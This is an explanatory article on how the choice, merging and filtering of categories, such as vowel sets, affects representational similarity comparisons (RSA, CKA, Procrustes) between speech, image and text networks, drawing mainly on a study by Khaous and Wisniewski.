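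As with cats and dogs, merging two vowels moves the difference between their prototypes into the deviations. If categories A and B have n(A) and n(B) items and prototypes p and q, the between-category scatter falls by

n(A) n(B) / (n(A) + n(B)) × ‖p − q‖²

and the within-category scatter rises by the same amount. Suppose a language has 100 recordings of a long vowel and 100 of its short counterpart, and their prototypes are 2 apart. Merging them moves 50 × 4 = 200 units of scatter from the prototypes to the deviations, and splitting them again moves it back. After merging, the prototype comparison no longer tests whether a network separates the long vowel from the short one, which becomes a hidden subcategory like those in the classifiers trained on merged labels.

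When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12, every representation's score rose, by 0.077 on average. The six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028, probably because many of the weak representations' errors are on fine distinctions, which merging removes from the test. The advantage of one strong speech network over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. An analyst who used only the 12 merged vowels would still find that training helps, but would underestimate how much it helps with the finer distinctions.

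Geographers call a similar difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. Correlations between district averages depend on the size of the districts and where their boundaries are, even when the population stays the same.

### Which recordings count

Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds, using eight of the 27 representations. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral baseline was ahead of the speech network, the gap moved from −0.047 to −0.002. Depending on the threshold, the spectral features therefore had a modest advantage or practically tied with the network.

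The researchers had expected the threshold to matter most in Russian, whose unstressed vowels are strongly reduced. Russian lost the most recordings, but its gap was only the fourth most affected. Across languages, a simple measure of how much the threshold changed the mix of vowels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the threshold's effect on the gap. Analysts therefore have to repeat the comparison at several thresholds to find out whether the threshold matters.

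Khaous and Wisniewski also expressed the effects of seven choices on the same scale, where the advantage of trained networks over spectral features is 9.4%:

| Choice | Change in the advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to compare | 10.7% | 9.5 to 12.1 |
| Minimum duration of a vowel | 8.6% | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| 28 or 12 English vowels | 8.3% | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Type of distance | 7.2% | −5.4 to 16.5 |
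| Which layer to use | −4.9% | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| Number of dimensions for Procrustes | −4.2% | −18.5 to 8.5 |
| Mean or median for the prototypes | 0.8% | −2.5 to 4.0 |

The intervals don't establish the paper's conclusion that the choice of vowels has a clearly larger effect than the others, because the effect of the minimum duration could be as large as 21%. The first row is also a different kind of quantity. It is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the gap over 500 random sets, which is positive whenever the sets give different results. Its interval is narrow because it describes many draws from one language, while most of the others reflect variation between languages.

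### Why a better measure cannot help

A similarity measure can ignore rotations of a network's space but not the choice of categories, which changes the table of prototypes itself. In matrix form, this table is

P = AX

where X has one row per item. Each row of A represents a category and contains 1/n for each of its n items and 0 for every other item. Rotating the network's space replaces X with XQ. The inner products between prototypes then become

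AXQ(AXQ)ᵀ = AXQQᵀXᵀAᵀ = AXXᵀAᵀ

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation. Q cancels but A doesn't. Different categories mean a different A and, in general, different inner products and distances.

For example, suppose network one misplaces only the vowel "e" and network two misplaces only "o". Network one would look perfect on a set of vowels without "e", as would network two on a set without "o". RSA, CKA and Procrustes would all give the correct result for either set. A measure that gave the same answer for both sets would have to ignore the errors that distinguish the networks.

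Analysts who compare individual items don't have to decide how to group them, but they still have to decide which ones to include. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that without averaging, the variation between random sets of vowels would become negligible, and their test confirmed the main part of this. However, comparing individual items also depends on differences between recordings of the same vowel, so it measures something different from comparing averages.

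### Choosing between measures

RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Some of this agreement comes from the large difference between trained and untrained networks. When the untrained networks and the image network were removed, leaving 16 representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. For English alone, they were between 0.64 and 0.86. Trained networks had an advantage over spectral features on all three measures, of 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for linear CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes, each on the measure's own scale.

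*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives mathematical reasons for this pattern. A high linear CKA guarantees a high Procrustes similarity, and RSA and CKA should usually rise and fall together. They can still rank networks differently because they weight shared features differently, and redundant features increase the disagreement.

Other studies have looked for the best measure by testing networks with known differences. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, applied 24 measures to six tests. In one test, they trained networks on labels with different amounts of random error and checked whether each measure gave higher similarity to networks with the same amount. No measure was best throughout. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs (sets of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other). In an example with image classifiers,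 CKA scored a perfect 1.00 on the label-error test and RSA scored 0.75. RSA did better on a test of how heavily the training images had been altered, with 0.98 against 0.90.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well the measures separate families of models. Average scores within and between families differed by 3.95 standard deviations for RSA, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* similarly found that the more freely a measure can transform one representation to match another, the less well it separates families. A measure that separates families well is useful for classifying models, but its scores don't necessarily reflect how similar two models are.

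Checking that requires a case where the true similarity is known. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) simulated brain recordings from several people and tested a step that gives everyone's data the same variances and covariances. When the true agreement between people was 1.00, the step raised measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, closer to the true value. When the true agreement was 0.30, it raised measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84, much further from the true value. With real recordings, an analyst would see an increase in both cases and couldn't tell which was an improvement.

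### Rankings of models and languages

Khaous and Wisniewski then asked whether these choices change the ranking of models or languages. The table gives the rank correlation between the rankings before and after each change. The smaller set excludes the untrained networks and the image network. The last column ranks languages by the gap between a speech network and a spectral baseline.

| What changed | All models | Smaller set of models | Languages, by score | Languages, by gap |
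|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duration | 0.92 (8 models) | not tested | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Type of distance | 0.93 | not tested | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Random set of 20 English vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Random set of 14 English vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 | not tested | not tested |
| Random set of 5 English vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 | not tested | not tested |
| RSA or Procrustes, English | 0.87 | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |

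The ranking of models stayed largely the same when the vowels changed, if the comparison included enough of them. With 14 or more, changing the vowels affected the ranking less than switching from RSA to Procrustes did, but with five the ranking became unreliable. This is a concern for languages with few vowels, such as Spanish and Mandarin, which have five and seven in these data.

Rankings of languages were much less stable. One reason may be that all models are tested on the same vowels within a language, so a change in the analysis often shifts their scores together. Vowels differ between languages, so the same change can affect one language's scores more than another's. With only 15 languages, the correlations are also imprecise. The correlation of 0.43, for example, has a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.81. Still, the results cast doubt on any claim that a multilingual speech model represents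 one language better than another if the data were prepared in only one way.

### Images and text

These effects may be larger or smaller in other kinds of data. The results for choosing and merging vowels come from English, the only language in the sample with enough vowels for a wide test. Categories used with networks in other fields also vary along many more dimensions than vowels described by two formants.

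The general problem does carry over to images and text, because analysts there also choose their categories before applying a measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 image collections, using individual images instead of prototypes. As with vowels, the relative order was more stable than the scores. The similarity of two networks could change considerably from one collection to another, but pairs that were relatively similar on one collection tended to be relatively similar on others, with an average correlation of 0.76.

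The relation between similarity and accuracy also depended on the kind of collection. Networks could be highly accurate on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, and still have quite different representations, but on collections with a single subject, such as flowers, the most accurate networks were also similar to each other. The items in a single-subject collection all belong to one broad category, so comparisons on it mainly involve differences that an analysis of broad categories would treat as within-category deviations.

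A few kinds of image and text have an external reference. Khaous and Wisniewski used one of them, a collection of artificial images generated from known factors called dSprites, to test how the choice of layer affects a comparison. In speech, reporting each network's best layer favours HuBERT Large over spectral features, because HuBERT Large has 25 layers to choose from and spectral features have only one version. They estimate that this accounts for 46% of HuBERT Large's advantage. On dSprites, the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 0.73 at its best layer, against 0.69 for the raw pixels. When they instead compared layers at the same relative depth in every network, the pixels beat all three trained networks.

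For text, colour words offer a partial reference because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that language models arranged colour words in partly the same way across languages but matched human colour perception only weakly, so agreement between languages didn't mean the arrangement was accurate. Calendars and maps could provide further references. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models represent the months as a circle and places on a map as a curved sheet.

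Most categories, such as furniture or emotions, have no such reference. An analyst can still check whether the result changes with other reasonable sets of categories, but can't find out which set gives the right answer. For CIFAR-10, they could repeat a prototype comparison for all 252 ways of choosing five of the ten categories.

### What researchers should report

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend naming every category, because no summary of the set predicts its effect. They also recommend reporting the rule for including inputs, with results for several versions of that rule, and comparing networks at the same relative depth. If categories can be merged or split, prototype and deviation scores for each version are also worth reporting.

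They say that, as far as they know, no one has measured the effect of the choice of categories, but neuroscientists already have a partial method. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* compared models by repeatedly resampling the stimuli (bootstrapping). *Statistical inference on representational geometries* resamples stimuli and participants together, and corrects for counting measurement noise three times. The resulting intervals show how much a comparison might change with new stimuli of the same kind.

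Bootstrapping works poorly for very small vowel sets. Drawing five vowels with replacement gives only 3.4 different vowels on average, and three vowels have just three pairwise distances. Bootstrapping also takes the existing categories as given, so testing the effect of merging long and short vowels or excluding short recordings requires separate analyses.
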